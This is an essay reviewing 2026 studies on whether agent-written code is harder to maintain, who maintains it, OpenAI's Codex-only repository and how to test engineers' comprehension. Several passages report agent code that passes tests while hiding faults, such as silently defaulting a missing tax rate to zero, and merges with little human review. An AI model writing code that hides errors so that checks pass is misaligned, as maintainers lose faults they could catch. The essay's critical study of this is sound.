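The agents' code had average erosion of 0.68 and verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 open-source Python projects. Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but the steps aren't comparable. Each agent step was a whole new requirement, and even late in a problem it changed lines equal to about 30% of the program. Each step in the open-source projects was one commit, which is usually much smaller. Erosion also rose in 53% of the open-source projects.

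Telling agents to avoid sloppy patterns improved the quality scores considerably. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. But the quality scores don't measure correctness, and the share of stages at which its program passed every test fell from 14.8%, the best result of any model, to 9.2%.

The agents also did worse as the problems went on, meeting the core requirements in 65% of first stages and 36% of last ones, while the cost of a stage more than doubled. The degraded code may have caused this, or the later stages may have been harder. Telling which requires setting the same task on two versions of the same code.

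### CodeThread: one task, two starting points

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built an experiment of this kind, called CodeThread. They started from four benchmarks made up of real changes to software projects, each with tests that show whether a solution works. Every task then went through the same steps:

1. The researchers delete the bodies of the functions that matter for the task and leave only their names and inputs.
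2. An agent gets a description of what the functions should do and writes them again.
3. The researchers keep the agent's version only if it passes the tests that the human original passed and has not already solved the real task by accident.
4. The same model attempts the real task twice, once on the human original and once on the agent's version.

The tests found no difference in behavior between the two starting points. If the model succeeds on one and fails on the other, the difference comes from the code it inherited or from luck, which can't be ruled out because each attempt was made only once.

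Patel and colleagues tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on human code and agent code. Averaged over the models, the solve rate was lower on agent code by 8.2 points for refactoring tasks and about 4 points for bug fixes. The biggest drop was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks come from professional codebases and often involve several files. It solved 45.2% of them on human code and 32.0% on agent code, a drop of 13.1 points when calculated before rounding.

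Models did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, equally well in one and better in three. The exceptions are mostly tiny. The FeatBench comparison uses only 16 tasks, so Claude's 6.2-point gain on agent code there is one more success, and GPT-5's 12.5-point drop is two fewer.

Adding up the published results avoids giving these small groups too much weight. The table covers the 406 tasks on which all four models can be compared.

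| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on agent code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 | 191 |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 |

Overall, the models' success rate was about 5.5 percentage points lower on code written by agents. GPT-5's rate did not drop, so AI-written code is not harder for every model to work with.

### What the complexity scores missed

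To find out why the results differed, Patel and colleagues looked at the 454 cases in which a model succeeded on one version and failed on the other. The model succeeded on the human version in 64.3% of these cases and on the agent's version in 35.7%. If the differences were due only to chance, the split would have been roughly even.

They had complete data for 405 of these cases and used a regression to test which features were associated with failure on the agent's version. Differences in the complexity of the inherited code did not predict failure. The odds ratio was 0.92 for cyclomatic complexity, 1.00 for cognitive complexity and 1.03 for Halstead volume, where 1 means no association.

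Changes to input checks and error handling did predict failure. When the agent's version handled bad input or errors differently from the human original, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). For example, if the probability were normally 60% (odds of 3 to 2), it would rise to about 73%. Failure on agent code was also more likely when the model added more lines to it than to the human version.

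The earlier example of a missing tax rate shows how this can escape a complexity score. Suppose the original billing code stops with an error:

```python
if region not in rates:
    raise MissingRate(region)
rate = rates[region]
```

An agent might write this instead:

```python
rate = rates.get(region, 0)
```

The agent's version uses a rate of zero when it finds none, and if no test covers that case, both versions pass. Months later, somebody adds a feature that relies on the error to send doubtful invoices to a person, but the agent's version never raises that error. The condition in the original adds 1 to both its cyclomatic and its cognitive complexity, while the agent's version adds nothing, so the code that hides the fault gets the better score on the dashboard. GitClear's count of error-hiding code measures this problem more directly than any complexity score does.

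A team that relies on static scores can therefore miss that its code is becoming harder to change. A more useful check is to list what each service should do when data is missing or malformed, and write tests for those cases.

The regression also has limits. It explains only a small part of the variation, and it relies on a language model's labels for the changes in behaviour. A person who checked 50 of those labels agreed with 48 on the distinction that mattered, and a second model's labels gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70. When the researchers looked at 262 failures on agent code individually, they could trace only 54 to the changed behaviour. The results also do not show that complexity is harmless. The interval for cyclomatic complexity runs from 0.53 to 1.61, so a moderate effect is still possible. The experiment compared versions of a few functions written to the same description,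 and did not test what happens when a codebase's total complexity grows by 40%.

Some failures may also come from flaws in the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that tests taken from open-source pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. The people who wrote CodeThread's tests were working on the human version, so their tests could fail an agent's version that raises a different but sensible error.

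### Whether AI-written code suits machines

In CodeThread, three of the four models did worse on agent code than on human code, and the fourth did no better. This counts against the argument, sometimes made in defense of code that is hard for humans to read, that humans will no longer need to read it. If agents found each other's code easier than human code, that argument would be reasonable on efficiency grounds, but acting on it would also lead directly to dependence on AI.

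Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, suggest that agents' difficulty in maintaining their own code has more to do with leftover faults than with style. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and had agents attempt each later change twice, once on top of the developers' earlier work and once on top of the agents' own. Over 1,996 such pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code. But two thirds of the codebases they had already modified failed an earlier test. Where their code passed every earlier test and had not already completed the next task, their success rate was 2.7 points higher on their own code, a difference that could be chance.

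This is hard to reconcile fully with CodeThread, where the inherited code had also passed its tests. The size of the work may explain the difference. Half of the projects that Pan and colleagues used have fewer than about 1,750 lines, and a typical change touched 17 lines in one file, whereas CodeThread's largest drop came on bigger jobs in professional codebases. Thorough tests may also catch the kind of changed behaviour that caused problems in CodeThread. Either way, agents have no clear advantage when they work on code written by agents.

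Newer models have replaced all four in CodeThread. They may leave fewer faults or handle inherited ones better, so the 13.1-point drop is not a reliable estimate for today's agents.

Neither experiment had people do the later task. Patel and colleagues left this out because it would have required recruiting many developers. Working with agent-written code might lower an agent's score on the later task by five points and a person's by twenty, or lower both equally, and only the first would deepen dependence on AI. Finding out which is true requires human participants, as in the trial where developers extended AI-assisted code.

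### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passes its tests

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had people judge the code. Four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests that addressed real problems in their own projects. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one, and they decided whether they would accept it.

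The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before, and rejected about a third. METR used the human acceptance rate as a baseline, so if maintainers accept 68% of human solutions and 34% of a model's, the model scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests.

Some rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others were for changes that passed the tests but broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem. Every study that treats passing tests as success, including CodeThread, will miss failures like these.

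METR does not take the result as a limit on what AI can do. The models had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now out of date.

Maintainers found GPT-5's code substantially lower in quality than code from Anthropic's models, but in CodeThread, GPT-5 was the only model that solved as many tasks on agent code as on human code. The studies used different tasks, so this may be a coincidence. It could also mean that code that maintainers dislike doesn't necessarily slow down the agent that wrote it. In that case, tests with agents would understate how much people are losing their ability to understand and maintain code.

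## Tracing who maintains AI-written files

Every commit records an author's name, so an analyst can take a file that an agent wrote and count how many later changes came from agents and how many from people. If the agents' share keeps rising, people are probably handing over maintenance as well as writing, and getting less practice at maintaining code.

### Computing the AI share of maintenance

The calculation has four steps:

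1. Find files that an agent created.
2. For each one, pick a file that a person created in the same project at about the same time.
3. Collect every later commit to both files, leaving out the ones that created them.
4. For each group, divide the agents' commits by all later commits.

The human-written files are there for comparison. If agents make 40% of the later changes to the billing service, they may simply be making 40% of all changes at the company. The two groups of files should be of similar age because changes tend to become less frequent in the months after a file is created.

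Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, applied this method to AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub from December 2024 to July 2025. They counted a file as AI-written if the commit that added it carried the account name of Claude Code, Cursor, Devin or the newer agent version of Copilot. They took up to ten such files and an equal number of human-written ones from each of 100 fairly popular projects, for a total of 508 of each kind. They then collected all later commits up to the end of January 2026, so every file had at least six months of follow-up.

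Agents made 259 of the 1,543 later commits to AI-written files (16.8%) and 119 of the 1,695 to human-written files (7.0%), so their share was about 2.4 times as high for AI-written files. People made the other 83% of the later commits to AI-written files.

The ratio shows that agents did a larger share of the work on files that agents had created, but not that those files needed an agent. A developer who had Copilot build a reporting page will probably ask Copilot to add a column too, out of habit. A typical commit changed only a small part of the file, so if the names on the commits are right, the 83% is also evidence that people could still make at least small changes to AI-written files in 2025.

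Sawada and colleagues give no margin of error for the ratio, and it could be wide. Commits from one project tend to resemble each other, so a single team that sends all its chores to Copilot could account for many of the 259.

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed individual lines of code in 215 AIDev projects and also found that people did most of the maintenance, making 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code. When the researchers copied Sawada and colleagues' design as closely as they could, the human share was 88.2%. Both studies use the same dataset, so this result checks the method more than it adds independent evidence.

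Some of the changes agents make to their own code aren't really maintenance. Rahman and colleagues read 20 commits in which Devin changed its own code and found that 14 continued the original task or did the next in a series of similar tasks, as did 6 of 20 such commits by Copilot. Half of Devin's changes to its own code came within three days of the merge, so an analyst will get a better measure of maintenance by leaving out changes made in the first few weeks.

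### Why another study found agents fixing their own work

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) seems to contradict all this. The researchers also used AIDev, but looked only for repairs, which they defined as later pull requests, merged within 30 days, that fixed a problem the first one had introduced. A language model decided which pull requests qualified, and the researchers checked it against human judgements. The agent that opened the original pull request also opened 69.6% of the repairs to agents' work, and people opened 27.4%.

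The table compares the results. The shares for Rahman and colleagues combine their figures for different agents.

| Study | What it counts | Agents' share on AI-written code | Agents' share on human-written code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawada and colleagues | Later commits to a file | 16.8% | 7.0% | 2.4 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Commits that change a line, by author | 12.3% | 3.1% | 4.0 |
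| Rahman and colleagues | The same, also counting agents credited as co-authors | 16.3% | 5.5% | 3.0 |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Repairs within 30 days | 72.6% | 10.9% | 6.7 |

The studies can all be right, because agents seem to do most of the early repairs while people do most of the work overall. Repairs are a small part of what happens to a file over six months, since only 4.5% of the agents' merged pull requests needed one within 30 days. An AI share of maintenance is therefore clear only if it comes with a definition of maintenance and a time period.

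The early repairs may still matter for comprehension. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues note that when a programmer abandons code, colleagues experienced with it tend to adopt it. They can do so only if they gained that experience while the programmer was still working on it. When an agent writes a change and then repairs it, no colleague gains that experience. In the billing example, the engineer who could fix the tangled version in twenty minutes had learned the code by patching it since spring. Nobody would have known where plan changes go if the agent had done that patching.

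### Sound, unused or avoided

Sawada and colleagues also found that AI-written files changed less often. In the first month, these files had about half as many commits as human-written files, though the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Over the whole period the difference was small, with 3.0 commits per AI-written file and 3.3 per human-written file.

The results also differ by agent. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the file count, Devin's files changed slightly more often than human-written ones, and the other agents' files changed less often. They also compared how long lines of code survived, using 44 combinations of methods for each group of agents. Code from the more closely supervised agents, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in 24 of the 44 comparisons and for less time in one. For Devin, 40 of the 44 showed no clear difference.

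Sawada and colleagues give three reasons people might leave AI-written files alone. The code may be good enough not to need changes, the program may hardly use it, or developers may avoid it because they find it hard to understand. Commit counts, like low churn, don't show which reason applies, and only the last is a sign of growing dependence.

Usage records can identify code that never runs. Code that engineers avoid changing is harder to spot, but nearby files can contain signs of it. Suppose the company introduces a discount for customers who pay yearly. The discount belongs in the file where the agent wrote the price calculation, but an engineer who isn't confident about changing that file might write a new one that applies the discount to the finished total. The agent's file then looks stable, and the next engineer has to understand two files.

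The type of change is a weaker clue. In Sawada and colleagues' data, 11.7% of commits to AI-written files fixed bugs, compared with 16.8% for human-written files, which is consistent with the AI-written code being sound. But their automatic classifier is right only about 78% of the time. Rahman and colleagues used language models to sort the commits, corrected for the models' errors, and found that about a quarter of changes fixed defects for both AI-written and human-written code.

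### Commits under the wrong name

All these counts rely on the names attached to commits and pull requests, which often don't show that an agent did the work. The biggest gap is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its commits appear under the account of the developer who ran it, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of them show any sign of Codex. Sawada and colleagues therefore left Codex out, although it opened 87% of the pull requests in a later version of AIDev.

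In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of AI coding agents. They found 843 commits by Codex, while the AIDev dataset lists 814,522 Codex pull requests. One reason for the gap is that teams often squash a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into one and can erase the agent's name. Claude Code is easier to find, mostly because commit messages credit it. Its account name appears on only 28,154 of the 850,157 commits traced to it, or 3.3%.

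Sawada and colleagues searched only for agents' account names, so they must have counted some AI-written commits as human. The AI share is therefore too low in both groups. The 16.8% is best read as a minimum and the 83% human share as a maximum, which may include work that people did with a lot of help from AI.

The same error can distort the ratio. Suppose AI wrote a fifth of the commits that carry people's names in both groups of files. The AI share would then be about 33% (16.8 + 0.2 × 83.2) for AI-written files and about 26% for human-written ones, and the true ratio would be 1.3 instead of 2.4. If AI wrote half of those commits, the shares would be 58% and 54%, and the ratio about 1.1. The true ratio would be higher than in these examples if people hide more AI use when they work on AI-written files.

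Other errors push in different directions:

- **AI-written files in the human group.** These make the two groups look more alike, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Rahman and colleagues estimated that 5.5% of AIDev's supposedly human pull requests show signs that AI wrote the code or the description. AI use that leaves no trace would add to this.
- **Missing files by Codex.** Leaving these out could push the AI share either way. People opened 38% of the repairs to Codex's work but only 5% of those to Copilot's, so including Codex might have lowered the share.
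- **Other automatic programs.** About a fifth of AIDev's human pull requests come from simpler bots, such as those that update software libraries. A method that treats every commit without an agent's name as human gives people credit for the bots' work.
- **Co-author credits.** Counting every commit that credits an agent can make the AI share too high, because a person may have written most of it.

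A company that studies its own services can avoid much of this guesswork. It can require developers to label every pull request as written by a person, an agent or both, and keep that label when it squashes the commits. It can also compare the labels with usage records from the agent's provider, as GitClear did for its study of heavy AI users.

It should then track both groups of files over time. If the AI share rises equally in both, the company is using agents more for everything. If it rises mainly for AI-written files, the engineers may be giving up on code they didn't write, and the company should ask them why.

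### OpenAI's repository without hand-written code

In one project at OpenAI, agents do all the maintenance because the team doesn't allow anyone to write code by hand. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers, later seven, used Codex to build a product for internal use, starting from an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, the repository had about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Codex wrote everything, including the tests and documentation. Lopopolo estimates that building the product this way took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

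The team organized the repository primarily for Codex to read. Codex can't access chat threads or what engineers remember from meetings, so the team put its plans, design rules and decisions into the repository, with a file of about 100 lines as a table of contents. Automatic checks control which parts of the program may depend on which others. Lopopolo accepts code that doesn't match people's stylistic preferences, as long as it is correct, maintainable and legible to Codex in later sessions.

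Much of this would help people too. A record of why the program rounds up in one place and down in another would have helped the engineers with the billing fault. But the files are useful only to people who read them, and there are about 140,000 lines for each of the seven engineers.

Codex also copied poor patterns that were already in the code. At first the team spent every Friday cleaning up, then had Codex do most of the cleaning in the background. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

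Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, notes in *Harness Engineering* that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. She also finds no account of how the team checked that the product worked as intended.

### Whether anybody reviewed the changes

Some later accounts make the experiment sound more extreme than it was. Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, an interview with Lopopolo, has "0% human review" in its full title, and its introduction says that no human reviewed code before it was merged. OpenAI's own page says, "Humans may review pull requests, but aren't required to," and adds that agents had taken over almost all the reviewing.

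Lopopolo's own words in the interview are closer to OpenAI's page. He says most human review now happens after merging, so some may happen before. He mentions glancing at changes before sending them on, and describes a newer system that passes finished work to a person to accept or reject. Somebody also has to approve a basic test of the app before each release. So the team did some human review before merging but didn't require it.

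Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), based on another interview, reports that pull requests began to arrive faster than the team could read them when the third engineer joined. People still approved or rejected the clean-up changes that automatic jobs proposed. According to OpenAI's page, most of these took less than a minute to review, which is hardly enough time to learn how the code works.

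Tessl also reports that output grew from 3.5 to 70 pull requests per engineer per week. OpenAI's page gives 3.5 as a daily figure, so the increase was probably about fourfold, not twentyfold.

### Telling inability from choice

People wrote none of this code because Lopopolo had decided that they wouldn't. He wanted to force the team to find out what Codex needed in order to do the whole job. The AI share of maintenance is 100%, but that figure can't show whether the engineers would be able to change the code themselves. (A search for agents' account names might not even find the 100%. If Codex's commits appeared under the engineers' names, as they usually do, it would credit the million lines to seven very productive people.)

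There are some signs that the engineers' understanding of the code has suffered. Lopopolo told Latent Space that he had "lost track very often of what the actual state of the code looks like". A colleague once replaced the component that let Codex control the app, and Lopopolo kept using it without noticing the change. The team meets for 45 minutes every day, partly to share what each person knows about the current state of the code. But Lopopolo still spends much of his time steering the hardest reorganisations of the code, which must take some understanding of how it fits together. Engineers on large human teams also lose track of each other's work.

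Tessl reports that each new engineer made the team faster within two weeks. This may not show that the engineers understood the code, because they worked on it only through Codex. They may have learned to direct the agent without learning how the program works.

The most direct test would be to suspend the rule for a few ordinary changes and have the engineers make them without AI. Lopopolo's estimate gives a rough baseline. If those changes take about ten times as long as they do with Codex, the delay is what you would expect from giving up a fast tool. If they take thirty times as long, or the engineers keep breaking parts of the program they didn't know about, the team has also lost some of its ability to maintain the code.

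The team already stores its Codex sessions, so what engineers wrote when the agent got stuck could provide some evidence before anyone runs such a test. An engineer who named the faulty function and explained what was wrong with it could probably have fixed it by hand, while one who just described the symptom again and asked Codex to keep trying may have had no other option.

The answer can also change over time, because engineers who choose not to touch the code for two years may lose the ability to work on it. Engineers who joined later are the ones to test first, since they missed the early months, when Codex was weaker and the team had to pay close attention to the code.

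## Testing whether the people responsible understand the code

Before a company tests its engineers, it has to decide what they should know. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur called this knowledge the programmers' "theory" of the program and argued that the code and its documents can never contain all of it. Programmers who have the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world, why it is the way it is, and how best to fit in a change.

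One of Naur's examples is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A second team that wanted to extend it had the full code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice from the original team. Even so, several of the second team's major proposals ignored features that the documents discussed at length, and would have patched the compiler in ways that ruined its design. The original programmers saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original team's advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions around it had made it ineffective.

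Naur says a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and people notice the death only when they need a change that nobody can make intelligently. By this standard, a billing service that an agent wrote and nobody read was never alive, because no team ever held its theory.

Naur also thought it strictly impossible to rebuild a program's theory from documents alone, and advised new teams to throw the old program away and write their own. Two cases are weak evidence for such a strong claim. It is more plausible that rebuilding the theory takes time, and that people who skip it tend to make changes that fit the program badly. Agents have made it much easier to follow Naur's advice and start again, but if an agent does the rewriting, the new team still has no theory of the new program.

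### Cognitive debt and its rival meanings

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) applies Naur's idea to teams that use AI. By week eight of a semester-long course Storey taught, one student team could hardly make a simple change to its software product without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code, but none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. Storey calls this loss of shared understanding cognitive debt. She distinguishes it from technical debt, which lies in the code itself, and from intent debt, which builds up when nobody writes down a system's goals and the reasons behind it.

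Storey's explanation is that people who write code, even bad code, learn something about it, while people who accept an AI's code may not. But the student team is only an anecdote, and there was no similar team that worked without AI for comparison. Storey also lists warning signs, such as engineers who are reluctant to change the system or whose changes have unexpected results. These signs can have other causes, so they are more useful for deciding where to test than for measuring the debt.

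Others use the term "cognitive debt" differently. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) reviews 76 sources, mostly articles by working software developers. Some describe comprehension debt, usually meaning what one developer fails to understand, and others describe verification debt, meaning changes that people approved without fully reading them. Storey notes that brain researchers have used "cognitive debt" for weaker mental engagement in people who work with AI. A claim that cognitive debt is rising could therefore be about a developer's mental engagement, her knowledge of one file or her team's knowledge of a whole system.

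The 76 sources aren't independent of each other either, because many are articles responding to a blog post by Storey that made the term popular in February 2026. Publication peaked the next month. Tavantzis and colleagues don't estimate how common the problem is.

They define the debt relative to the work a person or team has to do, now or later, so it depends on the job. An engineer who only edits the wording of invoices can know nothing about the code that calculates tax and still have no debt. A fair test therefore covers work the team is likely to face.

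### What each kind of question measures

Researchers have several ways to test whether somebody understands code. The table shows how each might look for the billing service.

| Test | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Which of these two tax calculations is in your code? | Memory of the text |
| Purpose | Why does the program round up here and down there? | Knowledge of what the code is for |
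| Prediction | If we delete this condition, whose invoice changes? | Ability to foresee the effect of a change |
| Planted faults | This file contains some mistakes. Which lines are wrong? | Ability to notice code that misbehaves |
| Self-report | How well do you understand this file, from 1 to 5? | Confidence |

Questions that test recall of the code are easy to score but matter least, because a maintainer can open the file and look. Questions about why the code does something come closer to testing what Naur called the programmer's theory of the program, and they would also suit someone who wrote a proof with AI. They need a careful marker, because an AI agent may have had no reason for a choice such as rounding up. If so, the right answer is that there was no reason, and an engineer who confidently cites tax law is wrong.

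Asking people to predict what a change to the code will do is the easiest test to mark fairly, since anyone can make the change and run the program. Asking them to find planted faults resembles real debugging, but planted faults tend to be small slips, such as a plus sign that should be a minus. A real fault, such as a billing program charging customers twice, could come from a mistaken idea of what counts as an active plan, and no single line would look wrong.

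### Learning a new library with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when they work with AI. They had 52 software engineers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Some of the engineers, chosen at random, could consult an AI assistant, which the website AI Productivity identifies as GPT-4o in a chat window. All the engineers then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

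The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the gap was widest on debugging questions. The AI group took about 23 minutes over the tasks and the other group about 25, which is not a statistically significant difference, so the AI users learned less without clearly saving time. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on AI and skill formation, calls the result a 17% reduction, but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score.

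The engineers without AI also ran into more errors while they worked. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that these errors helped them grasp the main ideas of the library, Trio. That would explain why debugging suffered most in the AI group. People who delegated the work to the assistant scored lowest, but the engineers chose how to use it, and those who found Trio hard or dull may have delegated more.

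The quiz covered the library, not the code the engineers had just written. They took it straight after a short session, so it can't show what they would have learned over months. It also provides little evidence on whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have. It is relevant to dependence mainly because of newcomers. If they learn less from each task, in ten years a company will have fewer people who can debug without AI.

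### Recognising and explaining one's own code

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students about code they had produced themselves. The students built a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board, and the researchers randomly gave each of them one of two AI tools. One was a coding agent that edited the student's files directly. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the files and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so its users had to write the program themselves.

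The students did not know that they would be tested afterward. When they had finished, a language model wrote questions about each student's own program. While answering, the students could see only the code snippets included in the questions. The table shows the average scores.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two versions is yours? | 59% | 96% |
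| What does this code do? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Students who used agents did little better than chance at recognising their own code. That is the biggest gap in the table, but it reflects memory, and students can hardly be expected to remember lines they never typed. The 23-point gap on questions about the code's purpose is more worrying, because the students had the code on screen.

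The questions in the last row are the closest to maintenance, and the two groups scored almost the same on them. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions were too easy, or that people still learn how a website behaves when they work with an agent. The first explanation fits poorly with the results, since both groups got a quarter of the answers wrong. The experiment was also small enough that it could have missed a real difference of 15 points. It therefore supports the claim that agent users knew their code less well, but doesn't settle whether they were worse at predicting what a change would do.

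How students reviewed the agent's edits may have mattered too. The seven who accepted edits file by file averaged 78% on all the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let edits through by sending the next prompt. But the first group had also done better on a programming quiz beforehand. Its average was still lower than that of the chatbot users.

### Extending the game without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their game: a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time everybody used the restricted chatbot, so they couldn't have it do the work for them.

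The agent users scored 3.8 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 16 points lower to 24 points higher, so the experiment doesn't show which group was better. Balepur and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the difference into three parts:

- The agent users' first version met more of the requirements, which added 17.7 points.
- Their poorer comprehension took away 20.4 points.
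- Everything else added 6.5 points, which could easily be chance.

Among students whose first versions worked equally well, the result reverses and the agent users do worse. The claim that poor comprehension made the code harder to extend is based on this comparison.

The adjusted comparison matches students on the quality of their first version, but a good first version is weaker evidence of programming skill for agent users, because the agent may have done the programming. Students with better scores on the earlier programming quiz built better first versions in the chatbot group, but not in the agent group. Matching therefore tends to compare strong programmers who used the chatbot with average programmers who used the agent. The average programmers would do worse at the second task even if using an agent had not reduced their understanding. The model adjusts for the quiz scores, but twelve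 multiple-choice questions are a rough measure of skill.

The unadjusted result is also more relevant to a company in an outage, because its engineers start from whatever code the agent left, including its good parts. But these students were extending a file of about 125 lines that they had finished within about the past two hours, while the billing engineers would be returning to a much larger program after eight months.

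### Finding planted faults

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested the same people on code they had written with and without AI. The 35 participants were a mix of students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program by hand and another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of a third task. The experimenter then planted four faults in each participant's own two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, and the participants had to find them. The researchers had not told them about this part beforehand, so that nobody would study the code in preparation.

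| Code | Planted faults found | Time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Participants were 20% faster with code they had written by hand and found 11% more of the faults (a difference of 8.5 percentage points). When the researchers combined speed and success and allowed for differences in skill, the advantage was still significant, but only just (p = 0.043).

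AI saved ten minutes of programming and added half a minute of searching. But participants also missed about one extra fault for every three programs, and a single missed fault in a billing service can take far more than ten minutes to deal with.

The gap between AI-assisted code and unseen code was larger. Writing prompts, judging the answers and fitting them into a program seems to teach people a fair amount about the code. If an agent did all of this by itself, people would learn less, and their understanding of their own code would be closer to their understanding of unseen code. The experiment can't show how much closer, because it used a chat assistant and single-function programs.

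Memory explains part of the result. Participants said they had remembered the original line for 59% of the faults they found in handwritten code, but for only 34% of those they found in AI-assisted code. Such memories fade, so the advantage of having written the code by hand may shrink over the months, but none of these experiments retested people later.

People's ratings of their own understanding predicted performance better than one might expect. A rating one point higher was associated with about 20% less time per fault, and in Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students' self-ratings explained about a third of the variation in their scores. However, 18 of the 33 people who rated both of their programs in Oertel and colleagues' study gave them the same score. Storey also cites research in which people who accepted AI answers without much thought became more confident even when the AI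 was wrong. Self-ratings are good enough for a first look, as long as people aren't rewarded for high ones.

### Studies that found little difference

Some studies found no clear loss. *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) warns that quick gains from AI can hide a growing comprehension debt. But Oertel and colleagues report that the study, which had 21 participants, found no major difference in comprehension between working with AI and without it. Tavantzis and colleagues report from the same study that participants who let the AI lead finished their tasks but were worse at explaining the work and applying it elsewhere.

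Both accounts can be right, since the average can stay steady while one group does badly. But people were not randomly assigned to that group, and they may have relied on the AI because they were already struggling. Also, 21 people are too few to rule out a moderate average loss.

*Faster but Not Wiser*, another small study that Oertel and colleagues cite, found that 15 people got more done in an existing codebase with GitHub Copilot but understood the code no better. This doesn't show that Copilot harmed their understanding, though it is sometimes counted as evidence of harm.

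### From one person's code to a team's system

Shen and Tamkin tested whether people learned a skill, while Balepur and colleagues and Oertel and colleagues tested whether people understood small programs they had just made. Naur and Storey wrote about a team's knowledge of a large system over years, which is what the company needs on billing night. No experiment described here measures that knowledge.

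In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) used a system of realistic size. Ten experienced developers spent up to two and a quarter hours using Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar golf application of about 67,000 lines, then were asked to explain what they had done. One developer's code passed 112 of 136 automated tests, but the developer scored zero for understanding and said, "I didn't really look at any files." Another developer explained the work well, though the code passed only 31 tests. Working code is therefore poor evidence that its author understands it, even among professionals. The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show that Copilot caused the lack of understanding.

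Counting how many people can explain each file is a better way to measure a team than averaging individual scores, which can hide code that nobody understands. Suppose three engineers each understand a third of the billing system. Their average is 33% whether they understand different thirds, and so cover the whole system together, or all understand the same third, and nobody can explain the rest.

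### A test to run each quarter

Tavantzis and colleagues quote one developer's plan for a quarterly audit, in which the team picks high-churn files, checks which ones AI wrote, and sees whether two engineers can explain each one. Requiring two people is sensible because one may leave. Choosing files by churn is less sensible because it would never pick the billing service, whose churn was zero.

A company could test its engineers on a sample of twelve files of similar age and size, six written by AI agents and six by people. The sample should favour files whose failure would do the most damage, and include some that nobody has changed for at least six months. For each file, the company would pick two engineers at random from those who would have to repair it. Picking only the person who approved the code would make the team look better informed than it is.

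An engineer from another team should answer the same questions. Everybody can read the file during the test, so a good answer may come from clear code rather than prior knowledge. The outsider's score shows roughly how legible the file is, and the team's lead over the outsider shows how much its members know beyond what they can work out by reading the file. Oertel and colleagues' unseen programs served much the same purpose, and they also hint at how well people new to the code would maintain it.

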